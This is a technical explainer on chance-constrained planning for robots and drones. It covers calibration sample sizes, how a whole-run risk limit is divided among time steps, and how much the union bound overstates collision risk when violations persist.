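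*A level is not a rank* (Lalakiya, 2026) stresses that the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. With the minimum of 99,999 points, the margin is the largest recorded error, and there is a 37% chance that the true probability of exceeding that margin is above 0.001%. To be 95% confident that the probability is at most 0.001%, the designer needs about 300,000 points.

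Kushwaha and Biron collected their calibration data with random actions, but the trained robot visits different states, where the model's errors may be larger. Collecting more data the same way does not fix this. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that the mismatch generally violates the condition the guarantee depends on.

### How the conversion fails in practice

The most obvious failure is that no plan satisfies the constraints. *Convex Bound of Nonlinear Dynamical Errors for Covariance Steering* (2025) notes that lowering the risk level can make a problem infeasible because the required quantile becomes too large. The planner at least reports this, unless its designer has softened the constraints. Many controllers include a slack variable, which lets them violate a constraint at a heavy penalty so they always return an action. The certificate no longer holds when the controller uses the slack.

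Kushwaha and Biron's experiments include both outcomes. On a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the model was accurate and the margin was only 0.0009. The filter prevented every violation without reducing performance. For a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the margin was 1.78, larger than the robot's usual distance from the boundary, and the filter often needed slack. The robot lost 70% of its return, the score it was trained to maximise, but still broke the speed limit in 83% of steps, compared with 98% without the filter. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the lost return to a training penalty that discouraged fast movement even when the filter changed little. The margin did not come from a union bound, so splitting a whole-run limit over 1,000 steps would have made it even larger.

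A detour is harder to notice, because the plan is still valid but its route is longer than necessary. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who must keep away from the wall and so takes a longer line around the corner. The detour can be large. Suppose the drone's direct route is 100 m long and just touches the corner of a building halfway along. The drone flies 1,000 steps under a 1% whole-run limit, with the same sideways error of 20 cm. With the Gaussian margin, it passes 85 cm from the corner, which adds 1.5 cm to the route. With Cantelli's margin, it must pass 63 m from the corner, which adds 61 m.

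Users may not notice that a guarantee is vacuous. Software that follows the theory returns an infinite margin when the sample is too small, so the user can see the problem. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) describes how splitting the risk over the steps of a time series can make every prediction interval infinitely wide. But some software returns a finite margin anyway. Lalakiya ran 14 public functions from conformal-prediction libraries on samples too small for the requested level. Six raised an error, three returned an infinite bound, and five returned a finite number without any warning. One forecasting library calibrates on two points by default, and its 90% intervals contained the true value only 58% of the time. Users can check for this problem by comparing the sample size with $T/\Delta - 1$ before trusting a margin. For example, 95% coverage over a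 whole year of monthly predictions requires at least 239 calibration points.

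## Dividing the allowed risk among the steps

An equal split gives a drone the same risk allowance in open air as beside a wall. In open air it uses almost none of the allowance, and beside the wall it has to keep farther away than the whole-run limit requires. A planner can instead keep the total fixed at $\Delta$ and allow more risk at the steps where it improves the plan most. In an example from Ono and colleagues, a racing driver does best with a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one on the straight, where extra distance from the wall doesn't slow the car. They note that earlier planning work, including Nemirovski and Shapiro's in 2006, used the union bound with the same limit for every constraint.

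### What a little more risk is worth

Suppose each unit of margin at step $t$ adds $c_t$ to the cost of the plan. With normal noise, the margins together cost

$$C = \sum_t c_t\,\sigma_t\, z(\delta_t), \qquad z(\delta) = \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta), \qquad \sum_t \delta_t = \Delta.$$

A slightly higher limit at step $t$ allows a slightly narrower margin. The slope of $z$ is $-1/\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, so extra risk at step $t$ saves cost at the rate $c_t\sigma_t/\varphi(z(\delta_t))$. If this rate were higher at one step than at another, moving a little risk to the first from the second would lower the total cost and leave the sum unchanged. At the best split, the rate is therefore the same number $\lambda$ at every step:

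$$\frac{c_t\,\sigma_t}{\varphi\big(z(\delta_t)\big)} = \lambda \quad \text{for every } t.$$

For $\Delta$ up to 50%, $z$ is convex over the relevant range, and any split that satisfies the condition is the best one.

Suppose two steps each have $\sigma = 1$, a unit of margin costs 1 at the first step and 4 at the second, and $\Delta = 2\%$. An equal split gives each step 1% of risk and a margin of 2.326, for a total cost of $2.326 + 4 \times 2.326 = 11.63$. Another 0.1 percentage points of risk would save 0.036 at the first step and 0.144 at the second, so moving risk from the first step to the second lowers the total cost. The cost is lowest when the two rates of saving are equal, which happens with about 0.34% of risk at the first step and 1.66% at the second. The margins are then 2.70 and 2.13, and the total cost is 11.23.

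The higher-cost step gets nearly five times as much risk as the lower-cost one, but this saves only 3.5%. The saving is small because, with normal tails, doubling a step's risk reduces its margin only slightly. A step needs a margin of 2.33 with half of the 2% and 2.05 with all of it, so no split between these two steps could save more than 12%, whatever the cost ratio.

$\lambda$ also measures how quickly the plan's cost falls as the limit $\Delta$ increases, which is useful to whoever sets the limit. Here it is about 97 units per unit of probability, so relaxing $\Delta$ from 2.0% to 2.1% would save about 0.1 units. In a real plan, nobody knows the costs $c_t$ in advance, since they depend on the route. Many optimisation programs report them with the solution, as the multiplier (or shadow price) of each margin constraint.

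### When only a few steps are dangerous

Reallocating risk helps more when most steps need almost none. Suppose a run has 100 steps, $\Delta$ is 1%, and only five steps pass near an obstacle. An equal split gives each step 0.01% and a margin of $3.72\sigma$. If the other 95 steps are at least $6\sigma$ from any boundary, their combined risk is less than 0.00001%. The planner can then give almost all of the budget to the five near steps, about 0.2% each, which reduces their margin to $2.88\sigma$. For the drone with a sideways error of 20 cm, the margin falls from 74 cm to 58 cm.

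| Steps near a boundary, out of 100 | Limit at each of them | Margin | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $2.33\sigma$ | 37% |
| 5 | 0.2% | $2.88\sigma$ | 23% |
| 20 | 0.05% | $3.29\sigma$ | 12% |
| 50 | 0.02% | $3.54\sigma$ | 5% |
| 100 | 0.01% | $3.72\sigma$ | none |

Dividing the allowed risk unevenly among the steps can greatly improve a drone's plan when the route crosses open country and passes close to one building. It doesn't help in a uniform corridor, where every step is equally dangerous and extra safety margin reduces performance by the same amount at each step.

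If the planner knows only the mean and variance of the noise, the possible gain is larger but harder to achieve. Under the equal split, Cantelli's inequality requires a margin of $100\sigma$ at every step. If the five near steps get 0.18% each, their margin falls to about $24\sigma$. The other 95 steps must then share the remaining 0.1%, so they must stay $308\sigma$ from every boundary, or 62 m for the drone. A step $6\sigma$ away needs practically no risk under normal noise, but would need 2.7% under Cantelli's inequality, which is more than the whole budget.

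A modest cut in the margin can also open a closed route. Suppose the five dangerous steps lie in a gap between two posts, so that ten of the planner's 200 constraints matter. An equal split of the risk needs a margin of 78 cm on each side, while concentrating the risk on those ten needs 62 cm. A gap of 1.4 m (measured for the drone's centre) is therefore passable only with the second split. An indoor test by Ono and colleagues shows how much the route can matter. A vehicle could take a narrow passage or go around an obstacle. With the risk limit at 0.1% or 1%, it took the detour, with objective values of 3.84 and 3.64 respectively (lower is better). At 10% it used the passage, and the value fell to 1.21.

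An optimiser allows more risk at the steps where a safety margin would worsen its objective most, and those steps may be right next to a crowd. If some violations do more harm than others, a single risk budget lets the planner save fuel by taking its risk where a violation would do the most harm. Separate budgets for each kind of violation prevent this because risk can't be moved between them. In their air-taxi scenarios, Ono and colleagues allow a 10% risk of missing the right runway, a 10% risk of missing the scenic region, and a 0.01% risk of entering a no-fly zone.

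### Iterative risk allocation

Ono and Williams proposed a simple way to improve a split in 2008. It needs only a program that can find the best plan for fixed step limits. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a set of teaching notes, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Divide $\Delta$ equally among the constraints.
2. Turn the limits into margins and find the best plan.
3. Calculate the risk $p_t$ that this plan runs at each constraint. A constraint is binding if $p_t$ is within a small tolerance of its limit $\delta_t$.
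4. Wherever a constraint is not binding, take back part of what it leaves unused, by replacing $\delta_t$ with $\alpha\delta_t + (1-\alpha)p_t$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
5. Share the recovered risk equally among the binding constraints.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost barely changes or when all or none of the constraints bind.

In the example with five near steps, take $\alpha = 0.5$. The first round halves the limits at the 95 distant steps and recovers 0.475%. Each near step receives a fifth of that, which raises its limit from 0.01% to 0.105% and lowers its margin from $3.72\sigma$ to $3.08\sigma$, most of the way to the eventual $2.88\sigma$. The next two rounds bring the margin to $2.96\sigma$ and $2.92\sigma$.

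Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, explain why a round cannot raise the objective value. Taking back unused risk rules out some plans but not the current one, so it is still the best. Giving risk to the binding constraints then only adds possible plans. The limits never add up to more than $\Delta$, so a planner that runs out of time can stop after any round and use the plan it has.

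However, the method can stop before it reaches the best split. In the two-step example, both constraints bind at 1% because margin adds to the cost at both steps. Neither constraint has unused risk, so the method stops in the first round at a cost of 11.63, without finding the split that gives 11.23. It checks whether each constraint binds but ignores how much that constraint adds to the cost. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras describe their version as finding the optimal allocation, but it has the same stopping rule and so the same weakness. Once no unused risk is left, a planner can do better by comparing the multipliers and moving risk toward the constraints where added risk reduces the cost faster.

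### Optimising the plan and the split together

The planner can also treat the step limits as unknowns and solve for them along with the path. Ono and colleagues prove that this is a convex problem if four conditions hold:

- the cost is convex
- the allowed region is convex
- the feedback is fixed in advance
- $\Delta$ is at most 50%

When the feedback is fixed, the planner knows every $\sigma_t$ in advance, so the margin $\sigma_t z(\delta_t)$ is a convex function of $\delta_t$ alone. Standard methods can then find the best plan and the best split together, even in cases like the two-step example, where iterative reallocation gets stuck.

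Obstacles violate the second condition, because the free space around an obstacle is not convex. Ono and colleagues use a branch-and-bound search to choose which face of each obstacle the vehicle stays beyond at each step. Each complete set of choices leaves a convex problem, and the search uses linear problems that are faster to solve to rule out sets that cannot beat the best plan found so far. The search still grows exponentially with the number of obstacles.

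They tested it on a vehicle that had ten steps to cross a unit square past a randomly placed square obstacle with sides of 0.6. The whole-run limit was 1%. They repeated the test for 100 obstacle positions and estimated each plan's risk from a million simulated runs. The averages were:

| Method | Whole-run risk | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
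| Optimised split, no feedback | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 s |
| Optimised split, with feedback | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |

Both optimised versions had a lower cost than the equal split in all 100 cases. Without feedback, the optimised plans took 43 times the risk of the equal split and reduced the cost by 7%. An equal split can thus leave nearly all of the allowed risk unused and still lose little performance, again because normal tails are so thin. The optimised versions took much longer to compute. The paper's text gives the slowdown as a factor of two, but its table shows a factor of about 60 without feedback and 130 with it.

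Some of that improvement may be available for nothing. Ten steps and four faces make 40 constraints, and an equal split of 1% among them gives 0.025% each. The measured 0.022% would fit a plan that comes close to the obstacle at a single step. But Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, prove that the faces the planner has not picked need no risk at all, because it has switched their constraints off. The budget can therefore be split by obstacles and steps, leaving out the faces:

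$$\frac{\Delta}{T \times \text{number of obstacles}} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{\Delta}{T \times \text{total number of faces}}.$$

With five four-sided obstacles, ten steps and $\Delta = 5\%$, splitting the risk over obstacles and steps but not faces gives each constraint in use 0.1% instead of 0.025%, and reduces its margin from $3.48\sigma$ to $3.09\sigma$. This takes no extra optimisation, so there is little reason ever to split over faces.

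Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour's experiment doesn't isolate this gain, because the plans also used an iterative reallocation method from another paper and they report no comparison with an equal split. They planned a robot's path around two walls with uncertain positions, over ten steps with a 5% risk limit, in 100 instances. When the planner knew the means and covariances of the wall positions, about 4.8% of runs violated the constraint, so the split and the union bound together left almost none of the allowed risk unused. When it had to estimate them from 1,259 samples and allow for the estimation error, violations fell to between 1% and 2%. In this problem, not knowing the distribution left far more of the allowed risk unused than the union bound did.

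### Choosing the feedback as well

Stronger feedback reduces the spread $\sigma_t$ and so narrows the margin, though it usually takes more control effort. Feedback matters most at the steps where the margin most worsens the objective, which is a reason to choose the feedback and the risk split together. The problem is then no longer convex, because the margin is a product of two unknowns, $\sigma_t$ and $z(\delta_t)$.

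Mixing two acceptable plans can produce an unacceptable one. Suppose one plan has $\sigma = 1$ and a risk limit of 1% at some step, so its mean path must stay at least 2.33 from the boundary. Another has weaker feedback, with $\sigma = 3$ and a limit of 2%, and must stay at least 6.16 away. If both plans keep exactly these distances, the mean path of a plan halfway between them is 4.24 from the boundary. That plan has $\sigma = 2$ and a limit of 1.5%, so it needs 4.34. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* points out that the difficulty remains even when all the risks are small.

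The usual method is to alternate between choosing the feedback for a fixed split of the risk and choosing the split for that feedback. *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control* (Vitus and Tomlin, 2011) applied this method to a simulated vehicle with noisy position measurements and an allowed risk of 15%. The map had a shorter route through the bottom and a longer one through the top.

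| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Standard feedback, fixed in advance | 0.184 |
| Optimised feedback, ellipsoidal bound | 0.186 |
| Optimised feedback, equal split | 0.146 |
| Optimised feedback, one common limit raised until the budget is used | 0.120 |
| Feedback from the equal split, then optimised split | 0.116 |

With the standard feedback, the vehicle's vertical position was too uncertain for the bottom route. The ellipsoidal bound, an older substitute for the union bound, requires the allowed region to contain an ellipsoid that holds 85% of the probability for the whole trajectory. This requirement was so conservative that the vehicle again went over the top, with a failure probability of 0.4% when 15% was allowed.

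Replacing the equal split with an optimised one cut the cost by about a fifth, from 0.146 to 0.116. (Vitus and Tomlin give 26%, which is relative to the lower figure.) The cruder method in the fourth row achieved almost nine-tenths of that reduction. It gives every constraint the same limit, but raises that limit above $\Delta$ divided by the number of constraints until the plan's actual risks add up to $\Delta$. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from using risk that the equal split left unused, with little from fine-tuning the limits. This is one example, though, and the optimised split used feedback designed for the equal split, so optimising the feedback and the split together might lower the cost further.

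Pilipovsky and Tsiotras combine iterative risk allocation with covariance steering, a method that chooses the path and the feedback so that the final state has a given mean and a spread no larger than a given covariance. Earlier work on covariance steering had split the risk equally among the steps. They apply their method to a spacecraft approaching another within a line-of-sight cone, and report that the optimised solutions tend to let the final spread grow as large as the constraints permit. The controller has less need to suppress the noise when more risk is allowed at the tight steps. They also treat the choice of the split as a convex problem. That follows when the full problem is jointly convex in the plan and the split, but it isn't once the feedback is also optimised, so the claim needs a separate argument.

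Alternating has no guarantee of reaching even a local optimum, as *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) also notes. The controller in that paper avoids alternation by choosing from a menu. Its designers compute 125 feedback laws in advance, and each time the controller plans, it picks one of them for the whole planning horizon and optimises the split along with the choice. Since the spread $r_k$ under each law $k$ is a known number, the product can become a sum. If $m$ is the distance from the mean path to the boundary, then

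$$r_k\, z(\delta) \le m \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \log r_k + \log z(\delta) \le \log m,$$

and the right-hand form is convex for $\delta$ up to about 16%. Two other versions use the square root and the reciprocal of $z$.

In a test with ten planning steps, one obstacle and a 15% risk budget, the reciprocal version took 0.35 seconds per plan on average, the logarithmic version took 4.9 seconds, and trying every feedback law in turn took 224 seconds. These times come from a single simulated trajectory. The vehicle model uses a time step of 0.1, so if the unit is seconds, even the fastest version would be too slow to replan at every step on that computer. The paper does not compare objective values with those from an equal split, so it does not show how much the online reallocation helps.

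The controller also penalizes risk in its objective. If the penalty per unit of risk is higher than the saving $\lambda$, the planner leaves part of the risk budget unused. Raising the penalty tenfold made the vehicle take a longer route around the obstacle. This gives designers a convenient compromise between a hard limit alone and a penalty alone, since the cap on total risk applies however large or small the penalty is.

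### What a better split cannot recover

Ayton and Levine note that a plan can stay over-cautious even when the step limits use up the whole of $\Delta$. To see why, consider which plans an optimised split can reach. Some split accepts a plan exactly when the plan's step risks add up to at most $\Delta$. Optimising the split is therefore the same as replacing the whole-run limit with a limit on the expected number of violations:

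$$p_1 + \dots + p_T \le \Delta.$$

Suppose $\Delta = 1\%$ and a plan violates the constraint in 1% of runs, for five steps each time. The plan meets the whole-run limit, but its per-step violation probabilities add up to 5%, so it exceeds at least one step's limit however the 1% is divided.

In the example with five near steps, reallocation reduced the margin from $3.72\sigma$ to $2.88\sigma$. If violations at those five steps always coincided, the whole-run risk at that margin would be 0.2%, and a margin of $2.33\sigma$ would be enough. No division of the budget can reduce the margin to $2.33\sigma$, because the five risks are equal. Giving one step a larger share would tighten the limit at another, and the tightest limit would determine the margin at all five.

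Ono and colleagues argue that practical problems are usually closer to the favourable case, in which violations rarely coincide, because a vehicle cannot hit two separate obstacles at once and a collision at one step does not usually imply a collision at another. Their test with the random obstacle supports this, since the optimised plans ran 95% to 96% of the allowed risk. Their air-taxi flights fit less well. With optimised splits and a limit of 0.01% on entering a no-fly zone, the simulated risk was only 0.0026% to 0.0028%, so about three-quarters of the allowed risk went unused. Overlapping violations are one possible cause. The planner also counts a violation when the vehicle crosses the extended line of the chosen face, even if it is still outside the zone, and it may have reserved part of the allowed risk for the chance that the controls reach their limits.

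A finer time step widens the margin even with the best split. If the engineer makes the time step ten times shorter, the drone spends 50 steps near the obstacle instead of five. The best split then gives each of those 50 steps a risk of 0.02%, and the margin rises from $2.88\sigma$ to $3.54\sigma$.

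## Measuring how far the union bound overstates the risk

Even the best split of the allowed risk leaves a plan over-cautious if violations overlap. To see by how much, a designer needs only the average number of steps in violation among runs with at least one violation.

### Violating steps per bad run

Let $N$ be the number of violating steps in a run. Its mean is the sum of the step risks. Runs without a violation add nothing to that mean, so

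$$p_1 + \dots + p_T = \mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1)\;\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

$P(N \ge 1)$ is the whole-run risk. Dividing by it gives

$$\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_T}{P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T)} = \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The union bound overstates the whole-run risk by a factor equal to the mean number of violating steps among runs with at least one violation. This equality is exact for any dependence between steps, and the factor lies between 1 and $T$, the number of steps in a run.

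The ratio of the union bound to the actual risk is easy to estimate from simulations or operating records. Suppose 20 of 1,000 simulated runs contain a violation, and those 20 runs contain 140 violating steps in total. The union bound is then 14%, while 2% of runs contain a violation, so the ratio is 7. If the ratio stayed at 7 under a whole-run limit of 1%, a plan whose step risks added up to 1% would have a whole-run risk of about 0.14%. The designer could then relax the step limits, but would need to check the new plan separately because its ratio could be different.

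### Independent violations

If violations are independent, the union bound is only slightly over-cautious at the limits most people set. For example, 100 steps at 0.01% each give a whole-run risk of 0.995% against a limit of 1%. Splitting the risk unevenly hardly changes this, because the whole-run risk for independent violations is always between $1 - e^{-s}$ and $s$, where $s$ is the sum of the step risks. The bound therefore overstates the risk by at most about $s^2/2$.

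Ono and colleagues use this calculation to defend risk allocation. They treat independence as a rough approximation to practice, so the bound overstates the risk by an amount of order $\Delta^2$, which is small because users typically want a risk limit $\Delta$ below 1%. One of their flight-planning tests is consistent with this argument. They planned a 15-minute flight in one-minute steps under limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% on the probability of hitting an obstacle, and simulated each plan ten million times. The simulated risks were 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%. At the 0.1% limit, the runs that hit an obstacle averaged at most 1.04 violating steps.

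The drone in the earlier examples is another favourable case. Its margin is 74 cm, and when it crosses the boundary, it typically overshoots by only about 5 cm. The feedback removes a fifth of the sideways error at each step, so it then pulls the drone back by about 16 cm, and only a fairly strong gust in the same direction can keep it outside. A violation has about a 19% chance of continuing into the next step, so the average violation lasts 1.2 steps.

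### Violations that persist

The defence fails when a violation usually continues for many steps, even if $\Delta$ is made smaller. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% risk of violation, and a violation has a 90% chance of continuing into the next step. For the step risk to stay at 1%, as many runs must enter violation at each step as leave it. A tenth of the 1% in violation leave, so 0.1% of all runs must enter from the 99% that are safe. A safe run therefore has a $0.001/0.99 = 0.101\%$ chance of entering violation at the next step.

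A run avoids violation altogether if it is safe at the first step and does not enter violation at any of the next 99:

$$P(\text{no violation}) = 0.99 \times (1 - 0.00101)^{99} = 0.896.$$

The whole-run risk is 0.104, while the step risks add up to 1.00, so the ratio is 9.6. It is close to 10 because a violation with a 90% chance of continuing at each step lasts ten steps on average. The end of the run cuts some violations short, which lowers the ratio, and a few runs have more than one violation, which raises it.

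The table repeats the calculation for other degrees of persistence, and for step risks a hundred times smaller.

| Chance that a violation continues | Whole-run risk if the step risks add up to 100% | Ratio | Whole-run risk if they add up to 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 63.4% | 1.6 | 0.995% | 1.005 |
| 50% | 40.0% | 2.5 | 0.504% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10.4% | 9.6 | 0.109% | 9.2 |
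| 99% | 2.0% | 50 | 0.020% | 50 |
| 100% | 1.0% | 100 | 0.010% | 100 |

Reducing the step risks a hundredfold brings the ratio down to almost exactly 1 for independent steps but barely changes it for persistent violations. A stricter limit makes two separate violations in one run very unlikely, but any violation that does begin lasts just as long unless the wider margin also shortens it, as it does for the drone.

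How much this overstatement widens the safety margin depends on the tails of the noise. In the 90% row with a whole-run limit of 1%, an equal split allows each step a risk of 0.01%, which requires a margin of $3.72\sigma$ under normal noise. If the persistence stayed the same, each step could have a risk of 0.092% without breaking the whole-run limit, and $3.11\sigma$ would be enough. Overstating the risk ninefold therefore widens the margin by only a fifth. If the designer knows only the mean and variance and uses Cantelli's inequality, the same two risk levels require $100\sigma$ and $33\sigma$, so the overstatement triples the margin.

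### One unknown that lasts the whole run

The bottom row of the table describes a system in which one unknown constant determines whether each step is a violation. Suppose a drone flies beside a straight wall, and the only uncertainty is a map error that shifts the whole wall by the same unknown amount. The drone is in violation at every step if the error is larger than the margin, and at no step otherwise, so the whole-run risk equals the step risk and the ratio is $T$, the largest possible. A margin of $2.33\sigma$ would keep the risk at 1% for a flight of any length, but the union bound requires $3.72\sigma$ for 100 steps and $4.26\sigma$ for 1,000.

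Real systems usually combine such constants with noise that changes from step to step. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, treat independence and what they call total dependence as opposite ends of a range. Falling debris or a stream of people is close to the independent end, because knowing what happens at one moment barely helps predict the next. A pillar in an uncertain position is at the other end, because a single random draw determines every collision along the path.

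*Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* includes two simulations in which an unknown quantity stays fixed throughout each run. In one, a drone carries a payload of unknown mass. In the other, a car meets a pedestrian whose tendency to keep walking or to avoid the car is unknown. The risk limit was 5% over 20 time steps. A planner using the union bound and an optimised split of that risk had violations in 1.3% of drone runs and 0.3% of driving runs, about a quarter and a seventeenth of the allowed risk. The union bound may not explain the whole gap, because this planner also approximated the state as normally distributed.

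### Time steps that miss violations or count them repeatedly

The planner checks a robot's continuous motion only at separate moments, so the sum of the step risks depends on how often it checks. Suppose that in 1% of runs the robot overlaps an obstacle once, for 2 seconds, at a random time. A planner that checks every $h$ seconds then finds the robot in collision at an average of $2/h$ checks per run with a collision.

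| Time between checks | Checks in collision per bad run (average) | Sum of step risks | Actual whole-run risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 2 s | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 s | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 s | 20 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.01 s | 200 | 200% | 1% |

With checks every 10 seconds, the planner misses four collisions in five, and the sum is well below the true risk. The union bound still holds for the moments the planner checks, but not for the continuous motion. With checks every 0.01 seconds, the sum is above 100%, so it places no useful limit on the risk. Schmid and colleagues had the same problem when they used Boole's inequality to evaluate policies, because one minus the sum of the step risks, taken as the probability of safety, can be negative.

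In Ono and colleagues' plot of their flight-planning test, the planned path appears to cut across the obstacle between two of the one-minute steps. They attribute this to the time steps and say that tightening the constraints can fix it. A vehicle that flew through the obstacle would collide in far more than 9.53% of runs, so the simulation presumably checked for collisions only at the planned time steps. The union bound was therefore nearly tight for 15 widely spaced checks, and how tight it would be for the whole flight remains unknown.

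Paiola and colleagues observed both errors on a single path. A disc-shaped robot travelled 5 units in a straight line past a round obstacle whose position was uncertain, and a collision occurred if their centres came within 0.1 of each other. With 25 waypoints (the points at which the planner checks the path), the sum of the collision probabilities at the waypoints fell below the simulated collision probability. This happened because the waypoints were about 0.2 apart, so the circles of radius 0.1 around them did not overlap and covered only about three-quarters of the strip that the robot swept out. With 300 waypoints, the circles overlapped so heavily that an obstacle position inside the strip lay in about nine of them on average. As they added waypoints, the sum eventually reached 1, which would mean a certain collision, even on the safest path.

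Multiplying the chances of safety at each waypoint, as if they were independent, has the same faults as adding the risks. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) states that neither method is guaranteed to overestimate or underestimate the risk, because both ignore collisions between waypoints.

*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) proves that adding waypoints to a fixed path eventually makes both the summed and the multiplied estimates of collision probability useless. Under normally distributed noise, every point on the path has a collision probability of at least some $\varepsilon > 0$. With $k$ waypoints, the sum is at least $k\varepsilon$, which grows without limit, and the multiplied estimate is at least $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$, which tends to 1. A planner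 using either estimate with enough waypoints would therefore reject every path, whatever its true risk.

In their experiments with one robot moving in a plane, the paths had an average simulated collision probability of 1.01%. Adding the risks at each waypoint gave an estimate of 22.67%. Assuming independence and multiplying the probabilities of avoiding collision at each waypoint gave 20.35%, which removed hardly any of the error. Part of the overstatement may come from their approximation of the risk at each waypoint. If those risks were exact, a run that collides would be in collision at about 22 waypoints on average.

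Janson and colleagues suggest that the sums may still be useful for comparing paths, even though they are far too high as probabilities. This doesn't always work. When Paiola and colleagues optimised a path around two corners for increasing levels of uncertainty, the planner at one point switched to a nearly straight path, and the simulated risk fell while the sum rose.

### Counting entries into collision

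Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, replace the count of moments spent in collision with a count of entries into it. A run has only one first collision, so the probabilities that it happens in each time interval add up exactly to the whole-run risk. Calculating them is hard, however, because the planner would need to know how the states are distributed among the runs that are still safe. They therefore ask only that the run be safe at the start of the interval. For a run that starts outside the obstacles,

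$$P(\text{any collision}) \;\le\; \sum_i P\big(\text{safe at } t_i \text{ and in collision at some moment before } t_{i+1}\big).$$

If a run enters an obstacle and stays there for 50 steps, it adds 1 to this count but 50 to the union bound. The count overstates the risk by a factor equal to the mean number of intervals in which a bad run goes from safety into collision, and most bad runs do this once. In the earlier example with 90% persistence, 1% of runs start in violation and 0.1% enter at each of the next 99 steps, so the count is 0.109. The true risk is 0.104 and the union bound is 1.00. When the system is checked only at the steps, as in that example, the count equals the union bound minus the overlap between neighbouring steps, which makes it a simple pairwise bound.

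To cover the time between steps, Frey and colleagues assume that motion toward each boundary has a constant average speed and constant noise within an interval. A standard formula gives the chance of crossing the boundary. The formula becomes very simple when noise affects the vehicle's acceleration but not its position directly. For example, a car 10 cm from a wall hits it within a 0.1-second interval if it is approaching faster than 1 metre per second. The planner averages the chance of crossing over the possible positions and speeds, then adds the results for all boundaries.

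One study compared the union bound with its own method of estimating risk on a simulated Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that drives in the direction it faces. Both the car's motion and its measurements were noisy, and a feedback controller corrected it 60 times a second over runs of 2.5 seconds. A route was planned through a narrow passage with a 2% risk limit, and its risk was then recalculated with coarse and fine time steps. As the steps got finer, the union bound's estimate diverged, while the study's own estimate settled near the simulated risk.

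The larger test used randomly generated obstacles and two groups of plans, and simulated each plan 1,000 times to measure its risk. The first group had 100 "nominally safe" plans, in which only the intended path had to avoid the obstacles. Their mean simulated risk was 26.5%. The second group had 50 plans that had to meet a 10% risk limit according to the new estimate, and their mean simulated risk was 3.2%. The table gives the results for these 50 plans. The two middle methods in the table use a normal distribution to approximate the states of runs that have stayed safe so far.

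| Method | Mean estimate (simulated: 3.2%) | Median relative error | Plans not underestimated by more than 5% of their risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 51.7% | 1,162% | 100% |
| Normal approximation, checked at steps | 8.3% | 224% | 96% |
| Normal approximation, over intervals | 1.8% | 39% | 30% |
| Entries into collision | 3.8% | 41% | 86% |

The union bound's median error of 1,162% means that its estimate was typically more than 12 times the simulated risk. Its mean estimate of 51.7% is about five times the 10% limit, so a planner using it would have rejected at least some plans that were well within the limit. On the nominally safe plans, its mean estimate was 324%, and its median error was 948%, compared with 32% for the entry count. On the risk-limited plans, the normal approximation over intervals had a slightly smaller median error than the entry count, but it underestimated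 the risk of most plans, which makes it a poor basis for a safety limit.

The entry count also underestimated the risk of 14% of these plans by more than the 5% tolerance, so in practice it is not a guaranteed upper bound. It can be too low because the method approximates both the distribution of states and the motion within each interval. Frey and colleagues also used this estimate to choose the 50 plans, and an optimiser may favour plans whose risk it understates. Some of the apparent errors are probably sampling noise, since 1,000 runs at a risk of 3.2% give a standard error of about a sixth of that risk.

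The added accuracy requires little computing time. On a laptop, calculating the entry count took 0.316 seconds, compared with 0.034 seconds for the union bound's sum and 39.1 seconds for simulating 1,000 runs.

Frey and colleagues acknowledge that their sum can in principle also diverge as the steps become finer. This happens if the noise acts directly on position, as in Brownian motion. Once such a path touches a boundary, it crosses the boundary again and again within any short time, and finer steps reveal more of these crossings as separate entries. Their car avoids this because its noise acts on acceleration, so its position changes smoothly.

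## Calculating the whole-run risk more tightly

The union bound uses only the risk at each step. Frey and colleagues count entries into collision, which also uses the probability that neighbouring steps are both in violation. This removes most of the over-caution when violations persist. A planner with the joint distribution of all the steps, or a set of complete runs, can often get even closer to the true risk, but it needs more computing time or data.

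### Subtracting the overlap between pairs of steps

Take a single run that is in violation at $N$ steps. The union bound counts it $N$ times. Now subtract 1 for every pair of neighbouring steps that are both in violation. A violation that lasts five steps contains four such pairs, so it counts once. The result is the number of separate violations in the run, which is at least 1 in a bad run and 0 in any other. Averaging over runs gives

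$$P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_T) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \;-\; \sum_{t=2}^{T} P(E_{t-1} \cap E_t).$$

In the earlier example with 90% persistence, each of the 99 neighbouring pairs has an overlap of $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$. The bound is therefore $1.00 - 0.891 = 0.109$, close to the true risk of 0.104. If the persistence stays the same at wider margins, a planner using this bound can meet a 1% whole-run limit with a margin of $3.12\sigma$, compared with $3.72\sigma$ under the union bound.

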